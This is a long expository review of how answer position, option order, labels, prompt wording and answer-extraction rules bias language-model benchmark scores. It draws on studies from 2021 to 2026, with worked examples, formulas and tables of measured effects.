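# Exploiting and correcting position, order and wording biases in language model evaluation

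## What are position, order and wording biases, and how do they enter a score?

Researchers and companies compare large language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks use multiple choice because a program can easily mark it. But models' answers also depend on features of the input that have nothing to do with the question, such as the place of the right answer in the list, the letter in front of it, or the phrasing of the instructions. These effects are called position bias, order sensitivity and wording sensitivity. Whoever sets up a test has to choose an order, a set of labels and a wording, and that choice can change the score even when the model stays the same. An evaluator or developer can arrange the input so that these effects raise the score, or design the test so that they cancel out.

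### One question, step by step

MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 57 subjects, has a question about the SR latch, a simple memory circuit. It asks which input condition is not allowed when the latch is built from NOR gates. The four options run from "S=0, R=0" to "S=1, R=1", and the correct answer is the last one, D.

A bias can enter a score through any part of the evaluation protocol. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) describe four parts: a few-shot prompt, a set of option labels, a permutation (the order of the options) and an extraction function. The model's input combines the first three with the question and its options. The extraction function then maps the model's output to one of the options.

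**Few-shot examples** are solved questions that the evaluator places before the test question to show the model the task and the expected form of answer. If most of them happen to have the answer B, the model may lean towards B. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favoured answers that were frequent among the examples and answers that came near the end of the prompt. The second effect could outweigh the first. When three positive film reviews were followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, report that a standard set of five examples made position bias worse in some recent models, though hardly in the largest.

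**Option labels** are usually the letters A to D. A model is trained on ordinary text in which these letters appear at very different rates, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason why it may favour one of them. "A", for example, is probably a more common token in English than "D". (A token is a short piece of text that a model processes as a single unit.) Words used as labels have the same problem. In a topic-sorting task with the same number of texts in each class, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

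**The order of the options** normally comes from the dataset or a random shuffle. In the latch question, the right answer is last. An evaluator could just as easily put it first, and a person who understood the circuit would hardly notice.

**Extraction** depends on what the model produces. In direct answering, the prompt asks for the option label immediately, while in chain of thought it asks the model to write out its reasoning first, sometimes just with the phrase "Let's think step by step". A thinking model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

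When a model answers directly, the evaluator can skip the text and take the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The default MMLU task in lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source testing program, works this way, as Lyu (2026) points out in *Same Answer, New Box*. When a model writes out its reasoning, a program has to find the answer in the text. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 multiple-choice results from outside the models' training domain, 13 of which came from generated text.

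Such programs rely on simple patterns. The code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, looks first for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" and a letter, then for the last free-standing letter from A to J. If all three fail, it picks an option at random. Suppose a model replies to the latch question with "A latch of this kind forbids S=1, R=1." The reply is correct, but its only free-standing letter from A to J is the opening article, so the code would read it as option A and mark it wrong.

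In a real case shown by Lyu, a model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and gets no credit, because the rule accepts only a letter inside a LaTeX box, the notation many models trained on mathematics use for final answers. Another rule uses the first character of the whole reply when it finds no box, so a reply that opens with the word "Answer" counts as option A. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that mistook the "C" in a unit of measurement for the chosen option. Such mistakes affect some letters more than others, so they can make a model look biased towards A when the marking program causes the bias. They can also change scores substantially. On free-form mathematics questions, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports scores from 54.59% to 90.37% for the same stored outputs under three extraction rules.

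### Four reactions and how to tell them apart

Position bias is a tendency to choose or use an item because of its position in the input. A model with this bias might pick the last line of the latch question more often than the second, even when the lines have no letters in front of them. Label bias is a preference for an option symbol, regardless of the text that follows it. If the evaluator relabels the four lines B, D, A, C, a model with this bias still favors the line labeled A.

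In an ordinary test the two are hard to separate, since A is always first and D always last. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, drew 1,000 MMLU questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. The model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Those figures show option bias, the term used here for position bias and label bias together, but they do not show which of the two is at work. (Many papers write "selection bias" for much the same thing.)

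Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the effect of the option letters from that of position, one with the letters shuffled and one with the letters removed. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the right answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of that model's bias came from the letters. But llama-30B kept a pronounced bias without the letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on some benchmarks, perhaps because the letter and position biases had been partly offsetting each other.

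Order sensitivity means that a model's answer to a single question changes when only the order of the options changes. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) give an example in which GPT-4 answered "hen house", then switched to "outside of bedroom window" after they reordered some of the options. They suspect that this happens when a model is unsure between its top two or three candidates, so the order of the options decides which one it picks.

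A question counts as a flip if reordering the options changes the content of the model's answer, whether or not the letter changes. As *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) makes explicit, a model that answers "A" under every order has flipped, because it has picked a different option each time. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. A model can have a high flip rate without preferring any letter overall if its changes go in all directions.

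Wording sensitivity is a change in answers or scores when the same request is phrased or formatted differently. For example, the five prompt templates in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) differ only in details such as letter case and separators. The wording of the question itself can also matter. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes logically equivalent math comparison problems in which the presence of "more", "less" or "equal" biased the model's answer towards that word.

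### Documents and judges

Order also matters outside multiple choice. Li and colleagues define position bias for any input that consists of a question and several pieces of information, one of which contains what the model needs. Performance should stay the same wherever that piece appears.

Position bias can affect whole documents as well as answer options. Many applications run a search and give the model the results along with the user's question. To imitate this, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or end than in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the first position was generally the best.

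The other setting is the AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question. Its verdict can change when the evaluator swaps the answers, and *DIAL* (2026) notes that this effect varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. In *BayesJudge* (2026), for instance, one judge strongly favoured the second answer and another was close to neutral. The effect is greatest when the two answers are of similar quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suspicion that the placement of options matters most when their content leaves the model undecided.

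### From a bias to a score

A short formula connects these reactions to the number that an evaluator publishes. Let A(p) be the model's accuracy when the right answer stands at position p, and let q(p) be the share of questions in the test that have the right answer there. Then

score = Σ q(p) × A(p),

where the sum runs over all positions.

A model might have accuracies of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65 for the four positions. If the test spreads the right answers evenly, each q(p) is 0.25 and the score is 0.65. If every right answer is in first place, the same model scores 0.80 on the same questions. With 40% of the right answers in first place and 20% in each of the others, it scores 0.68. The bias can also lower the score, to 0.55 if every right answer is in third place.

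It helps to see what the individual questions are doing. Ok and colleagues show that, when each question appears once in every rotation of its options, A(p) is the sum of two parts: the questions that the model gets right in every order, and those flipping questions that it gets right when the answer stands at p. One way to arrive at the accuracies above, with 100 questions, is this:

| Place of the right answer | Right in every order | Flipping questions answered correctly | A(p) |
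|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.80 |
| Second | 50 | 10 of 30 | 0.60 |
| Third | 50 | 5 of 30 | 0.55 |
| Fourth | 50 | 15 of 30 | 0.65 |

The model gets the remaining 20 questions wrong in every order. Only the answers to the 30 flipping questions change with placement, so the gap between the best and worst positions cannot exceed the flip rate. A gap of 25 points therefore means that at least a quarter of the questions flip.

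Measured scores agree closely with the formula. When Zheng and colleagues moved every right answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D, llama-30B scored 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2%. The average of these scores, 53.4%, is close to the model's 53.1% on the original test. The two differ slightly because the original test has different questions for each answer position, and those with the answer at A may be a little easier or harder than those with the answer at D. The favoured position differs between models. Moving the answers to A raised llama-30B's score by about 15 points and lowered the score of the instruction-tuned version of falcon-40B by about 13.

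An uneven q(p) can arise without anyone intending to cheat. MMLU distributes its right answers evenly, but not every test does. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions tend to put the right answer in some positions more than others, so a benchmark they write could be uneven from the start. If the model under test tends to choose the same positions, its accuracy is inflated, as *SCOPE* (2025) warns.

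Wording fits the same formula if p stands for a phrasing instead of a position. A benchmark with a single prompt template puts all its weight on one phrasing. Spreading the weight evenly is harder for phrasings than for positions, because a question with four options has four positions, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask it.

"Correcting" a bias can therefore mean changing q(p) or changing the model's answers. The evaluator can change q(p) by placing the right answers evenly across positions, or by asking each question in several orders and averaging the marks. The example model then scores 0.65, but it still flips on 30 of the 100 questions. To change the model's answers, the evaluator can, for instance, adjust its letter probabilities or combine its choices from several orders into one. If that makes A(p) equal at all positions, q(p) no longer affects the score, but the score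 need not be 0.65. A correction that leaves the answers to the 70 stable questions unchanged could produce a score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80, depending on how many of the other 30 the model then answers correctly.

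## How strongly do current models react to the order of what they read?

The best-known figures on order effects come from a 2023 study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, which tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Scores differed by about 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders of the options. On abstract algebra, for example, GPT-4 scored 57% in the original order, 80% in the best case and 27% in the worst. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose these orders knowing the right answers, so the gaps show how far someone could move a score deliberately. An ordinary shuffle would move it much less.

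In the same year, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the pattern in long inputs now known by their paper's title, *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. When that passage was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points, and in the worst cases the model did worse than with no passages at all.

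Both effects are much smaller in most large models of 2026, at least in average scores. Individual answers still change with order more often than you would expect from those averages.

### Multiple-choice scores by position

Li and colleagues put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. The spread is a model's highest score across the four positions minus its lowest. They tested direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts, each with and without five solved examples. The table gives the spreads in percentage points, all without thinking mode. The numbers in the Qwen3 names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

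| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
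| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A spread of a point or two among the four scores means little, because the highest will usually exceed the lowest by chance even in a model with no bias. But with five examples in the prompt, the smallest model lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the right answer moved from A to B, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that size and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias. Reasoning reduces it for nearly every model in the table, but the effect of size is less consistent, since Qwen3-235B has wider spreads than Qwen3-32B whenever it answers directly. Even the largest models show the bias in some formats. DeepSeek-V4's spread ranges from 1.5 to 8.1 points depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.2's ranges from 2.2 to 8.1. GPT-5.2's spread is widest under the prompt that worked best for several other models.

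Results in English do not always carry over to other languages. Li and colleagues ran a chain-of-thought prompt on translated MMLU questions, 1,425 in each language. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese, against 3.6 in English, 4.1 in Spanish and 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese. Qwen3-32B reached 29.5 in Arabic but stayed below 4 in the other languages. DeepSeek-V4 never exceeded 3.4. Some isolated jumps like these may come from scoring errors rather than the models' choices. For instance, a marking rule that misread one letter in Chinese replies would also produce a large spread.

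### Are thinking models immune?

Li and colleagues also describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias, but they tested only two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking switched on. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores became more even, but DeepSeek-V4's were already nearly even under the same prompt without thinking, so the claim depends mostly on DeepSeek-V3.2.

Ku (2026) ran a wider check in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, giving eight thinking models the multiple-choice test used for admission to US law schools. Ku tested them on 1,037 questions with the five options in their original order and then shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%. Similar totals alone are weak evidence that a model is insensitive to order, because even a strongly biased model scores about the same on any two versions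 that spread the right answers evenly across the positions.

Among the six larger models, shuffling the options changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. The letters they chose did not depart detectably from an even spread. Two small models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model, changed on 25% to 30% of questions even though they also wrote out long reasoning. Their changes from wrong to right balanced those from right to wrong, and Ku attributes the changes to randomness. Repeated runs support this explanation. When Ku asked the same questions five times, these two models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of them.

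Long reasoning therefore did not make the small models stable. The test may have been too easy to reveal much about the large models, which answered 93% to 99% of the questions correctly and can have been uncertain about only a few. Ku also reports no shuffled run with thinking switched off, which would be needed to attribute the stability to thinking.

Results are worse on harder material. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) ran an audit called Facet-Probe in May 2026 on 18 models that accept both text and images. They reordered five kinds of material: answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. They presented each question in six orders and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same.

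Every model tested changed some answers when the order of its input changed. When only the answer options were reordered, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer on 9% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%, all with thinking on. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, changed its answer on 79%. Across the five kinds of material, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average rate, 13.4%. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* that the answers of 14 vision-language models depended on the order of the options and on the order of image and text.

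Some of these flips would have happened anyway, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues sent two Gemini models the same prompts six times without changing the order. After they subtracted the flips that occurred without reordering, about half to three quarters of the flip rate for option order in MMLU-Pro remained. On a set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 10% of questions when the order changed and on 3% when it did not. The Claude and ChatGPT models had no such control, so their rates are upper estimates of the effect of order.

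Paruchuri and colleagues also varied how long the Gemini models could think. On hard medical questions, raising the thinking limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut the flip rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41% to 28%. On MMLU-Pro, the rate stayed between 8% and 12% while accuracy rose to about 93%. More thinking helps on questions that require reasoning, but flips remained on both sets of questions.

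These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues', because a model can change its answers often and still have even scores if the changes favour no position overall. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives a clear example, using questions about social groups in which one of three options was "unknown". Testing a single fixed order instead of all three rotations would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the positions changed. "Nearly immune" therefore fairly describes the average scores of some large thinking models, but not their individual answers.

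### Long inputs

In Li and colleagues' test with 20 documents, the position of the relevant document matters little. Across positions, English scores vary by between 2.1 points (GPT-5.2) and 6.8 points (Qwen3-1.7B), and the largest variation in any language is 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Liu and colleagues surrounded the relevant passage with the closest matches a search system could find, whereas Li and colleagues chose the other documents at random.

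The effect of a problem's position can depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long prompt, with 50 problems per condition. When the rest of the prompt consisted of other problems with worked solutions, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed the accuracy of three of the four newest models by at most 6 points, even at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. When the other problems had no solutions, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with thinking on, fell from 100% to 68% in a prompt of only 8,000 tokens.

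In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models had often solved the wrong problem, so the drop in accuracy is probably not a simple failure to find the target. In a prompt full of unanswered questions, the last one is a natural choice for the one the user wants answered. Adding a second copy of the target at the end brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the normal level.

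Results from other recent tests also differ by task. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that accuracy often dips when the evidence lies in the middle of a long user history. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no such dip for exact facts about drugs, even when they filled 97.5% of a Claude model's context window. Looking up a fact by a unique name seems easier than deciding which of many related passages matters. Order can matter even when the task requires every item. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models* (Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues, 2025), some models asked to describe a list of topics left topics out or rearranged them.

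### Why position matters

One explanation starts from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each of its many layers updates the representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, using weights called attention. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking.

For example, suppose an input has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token's representation is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3, while the second token's is half token 1 and half token 2. The second layer averages these representations in the same way, so token 1 now contributes 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%, of the third token's representation. Token 2 contributes 28% and token 3 itself only 11%.

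Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this drift continues in a simplified transformer. After t layers, the share of any token j after the first is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As t grows, the share of the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. A second force works against this one. Many models encode the distance between tokens in a way that weakens attention to distant ones, which favours text close to the end of the prompt, where the question usually stands. Together the two forces favour the beginning and the end over the middle.

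Real models do not collapse onto their first token, partly because each layer carries a token's existing representation forward alongside the new mixture. The proof leaves out this step. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes it and finds that collapse is no longer inevitable. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions came close to the measured influence of each position, with about 85% less error than two simpler versions.

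Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the role of causal masking up to a point. On inputs no longer than those in its training, the score of Flan-UL2, which processes its input in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the answer. On longer inputs, its score dipped again when the answer was in the middle. Causal masking also means that a model can't use a question placed after the documents when it encodes them. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the material. This made models nearly perfect at looking up values in a long list of random codes, where the worst score had been 45.6%, but it hardly changed the results with documents.

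Models also tend to direct a large share of attention to the first token, even if it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components. Architectures that lack any one of the three still develop sinks, so a remedy for one design may not work in another.

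Models apparently also respond to the edges of a recognisable list, not only to absolute position. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured attention to whole documents in ten models and found it highest for the first and last in the list. They also use this pattern to reorder documents for higher accuracy. The pattern vanished when they removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]".

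Training also affects how strongly models react to position. Liu and colleagues suspected that instruction fine-tuning caused the dip, because instructions often come first in that data. But MPT-30B had the same dip before instruction fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap between its best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weakness to training data that seldom requires information from the middle, and reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that do require it greatly reduced the weakness. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts also reduced it.

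All of this concerns position. A preference for a letter needs a separate explanation, such as how often each letter appears in training text, and it may be more persistent. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that as model size increased, the preference for the first option declined more than the preference for the letter A.

### When the model is in doubt

A model's pull towards one position does not always change its answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that it does so mainly when the model is undecided, because the order gaps they measured were larger on tasks where the models made more errors. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order mattered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an example of a changed answer. Asked what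 energy a radiator gives off, the small model Phi-3-mini chose "heat" when that was option A. When "heat" was option B, its probability was 44%, and the model chose "electrical", now option A, with 56%.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied how uncertain the answer was. They asked five models 7,609 Italian questions with two possible answers, putting each question to each model twice and swapping the answers the second time. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage that contained the right answer. In the second, they removed the passage. In the third, they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, leaving no sound basis for a choice.

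With the passage, four of the five models' scores changed by only one or two points between the two orders. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 94.0% with the right answer first and 84.6% with it second. Without the passage, the gap for Gemini 1.5 grew from 2 points to 15. Given two irrelevant answers, Phi-4 chose the same answer 70.5% of the time when it came first and 28.8% when it came second.

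Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three levels of doubt are too few to establish that. Some models also failed to give a valid choice in about a quarter of cases, which lowered their scores. The general pattern is still clear, but the direction of the bias varies. Phi-4 favoured the second answer when the passage was missing and the first when both answers were irrelevant. When asked to pick the more persuasive of two online arguments, all five models favoured the second, possibly because rebuttals in online debates tend to follow the weaker argument.

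Doubt would also explain why large models and longer reasoning reduce order effects, since both leave the model unsure about fewer questions. But it is hard for a user to tell which questions those are. When Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were in their answers to medical questions, the flip rates were 9 to 62 points higher than the stated confidence implied.

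## How much of the effect of wording lies in the model, and how much in the scoring?

Changing only the format of a prompt once moved a language model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* after varying details such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the style of option labels. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most such differences come from how evaluators score answers, not from the models. Tests on newer models mostly support this claim for average scores, but individual answers still change with the wording, and some prompts still lower frontier models' scores by many points.

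### The 76-point gap

Sclar and colleagues used 19 multiple-choice tasks and 34 classification tasks. They wrote each prompt in ten randomly chosen formats, with one or five solved examples, and measured the gap between the best and worst format. The 76-point gap was an extreme case for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023. The median gap was 7.5 points. In a wider search over 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56 for GPT-3.5. All of these models are long out of date, so the figures are now only of historical interest.

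For their main results, Sclar and colleagues took the most probable option as the model's answer. They also tried prefix matching, in which the model writes a reply and a program checks whether it begins with the right answer. The median gaps in accuracy between formats then grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Some of that growth probably came from replies that named no valid option, because formats with many such replies also tended to have low accuracy.

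The two rules could even rank the formats in opposite orders. In one task, the model had to say whether a stereotype in a short passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. When answers were scored by option probabilities, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt, and 82.6% without them. Under prefix matching, it was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. If the colons had simply made the task harder for the model, accuracy should have dropped under both rules.

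### Letter probabilities and written answers

Option probabilities can be a poor guide to what a chat model would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to six chat models and recorded which option letter was most probable as the first token of the reply. They also let each model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. For three Mistral models, the answers differed on only 9% to 15% of questions, and accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

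One reason for the mismatch is that a chat model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, so the letter probabilities at that point describe a reply it was unlikely to give. A sample question in the prompt can also skew the letter probabilities toward its own answer. When Wang and colleagues included one ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time on survey questions, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in a model whose two kinds of answer already agreed.

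### Right answers that lose marks

A correct written answer can lose marks for its phrasing. In an example Hua and colleagues give from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The usual score for this benchmark, F1, combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Here "years" matches and "Fifty" does not, so both shares are one half and the answer scores 0.5. If another prompt leads the model to write "50 years", the score rises to 1, although the meaning is the same.

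Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, to find out how much of the reported wording sensitivity comes from such marking. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, their use of letters or numbers, and the reply format they requested. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by option probabilities. They also used an AI judge, given the question and the reference answer, to check whether the written answers of all seven models matched the reference.

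The contrast was largest for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, its accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The table compares the four open models under both scoring methods. The last column comes from a separate check of Gemma-2 by human raters.

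| Benchmark | Rank correlation, option probabilities | Rank correlation, AI judge | Questions always right or always wrong under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

This comparison changes both what is scored and how, because the AI judge reads written answers while the older method uses probabilities. One template specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will start with "I", so scoring the option letters as the next token would compare tokens the model was not about to write. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement needs a judge and how much comes from reading the reply instead of the probabilities.

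On the mathematics benchmark MATH, it was enough to use a program that extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either this program or the AI judge.

Hua and colleagues found the same effect in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised the mean score from 37% to 56%. Scoring probably caused much of the instability that researchers attributed to models of that period.

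### Stable averages, changing answers

The human ratings weaken the claim that wording hardly matters. Three raters marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model's answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability. But the models always output the most probable next token, so deliberate random sampling cannot explain the changes. The 73% also includes questions that a model got wrong every time, perhaps with different wrong answers. The average stays almost the same because gains and losses cancel, much as they do when only the order of the options changes.

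Some of the measured effect of wording comes from the test. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two small open models rephrase trivia questions and then answer the new versions. One question asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum). A rephrased version asked for the "geographical location", and Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence". This doesn't match the reference answer, so it counts as wrong, but the new question no longer asks for a city. Evaluators measuring sensitivity to wording have to check that each rephrased question keeps its original meaning.

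### Newer and larger models

Hua and colleagues' models were small or dated from 2024 and early 2025. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal thinking). They asked for the letter of the answer on six multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the prompts in four ways. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst variant of each kind of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

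| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Typos, split or merged words and similar damage | 6.5 | 9.3 |

Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by almost six points but barely affected Claude's. The table reports the worst variant, so a typical rewording would lower scores less. The typo test was also harsh, because each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo by default. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the language more standard and the questions easier.

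They also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from changes within the same question. Let r be the share of prompt variants under which a model answers a given question correctly. The total variance then has two parts:

total variance = variance of r between questions + average of r × (1 − r).

The second part, the variance within questions, is zero if the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under every variant, 10 wrong under every variant, and 10 right under half of the variants. The variance within questions is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, about 20% of the total variance of 0.1275. Romanou and colleagues found that this share was more than 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones.

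These percentages can be high simply because a benchmark has become easy. If a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right and the other three half the time, changes within questions account for 51% of the variance, even though its results change on only 3% of the questions. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figures include any random variation between runs and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

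*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a larger effect when it tested GPT-5.4 on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, using the standard prompts with solved examples. On five of six tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half of the right answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time. The paper therefore attributes the low score on that task to the prompt format, not to a limit on the model's legal ability.

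Reasoning does not reliably remove a model's sensitivity to wording. In Romanou and colleagues' test, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.4 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.8 points without it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more with thinking on, by an average of 14.7 points compared with about 9 in standard mode. With only 100 questions per task, that difference is weak evidence that thinking makes a model more fragile, but accuracy clearly fell in both modes.

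### Politeness, threats and personas

There is only weak evidence for the common advice to be polite to a model, threaten it or tell it that it is an expert. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked GPT-4o 50 questions and found 84.8% accuracy with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test in 2026 and averaged ten runs, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

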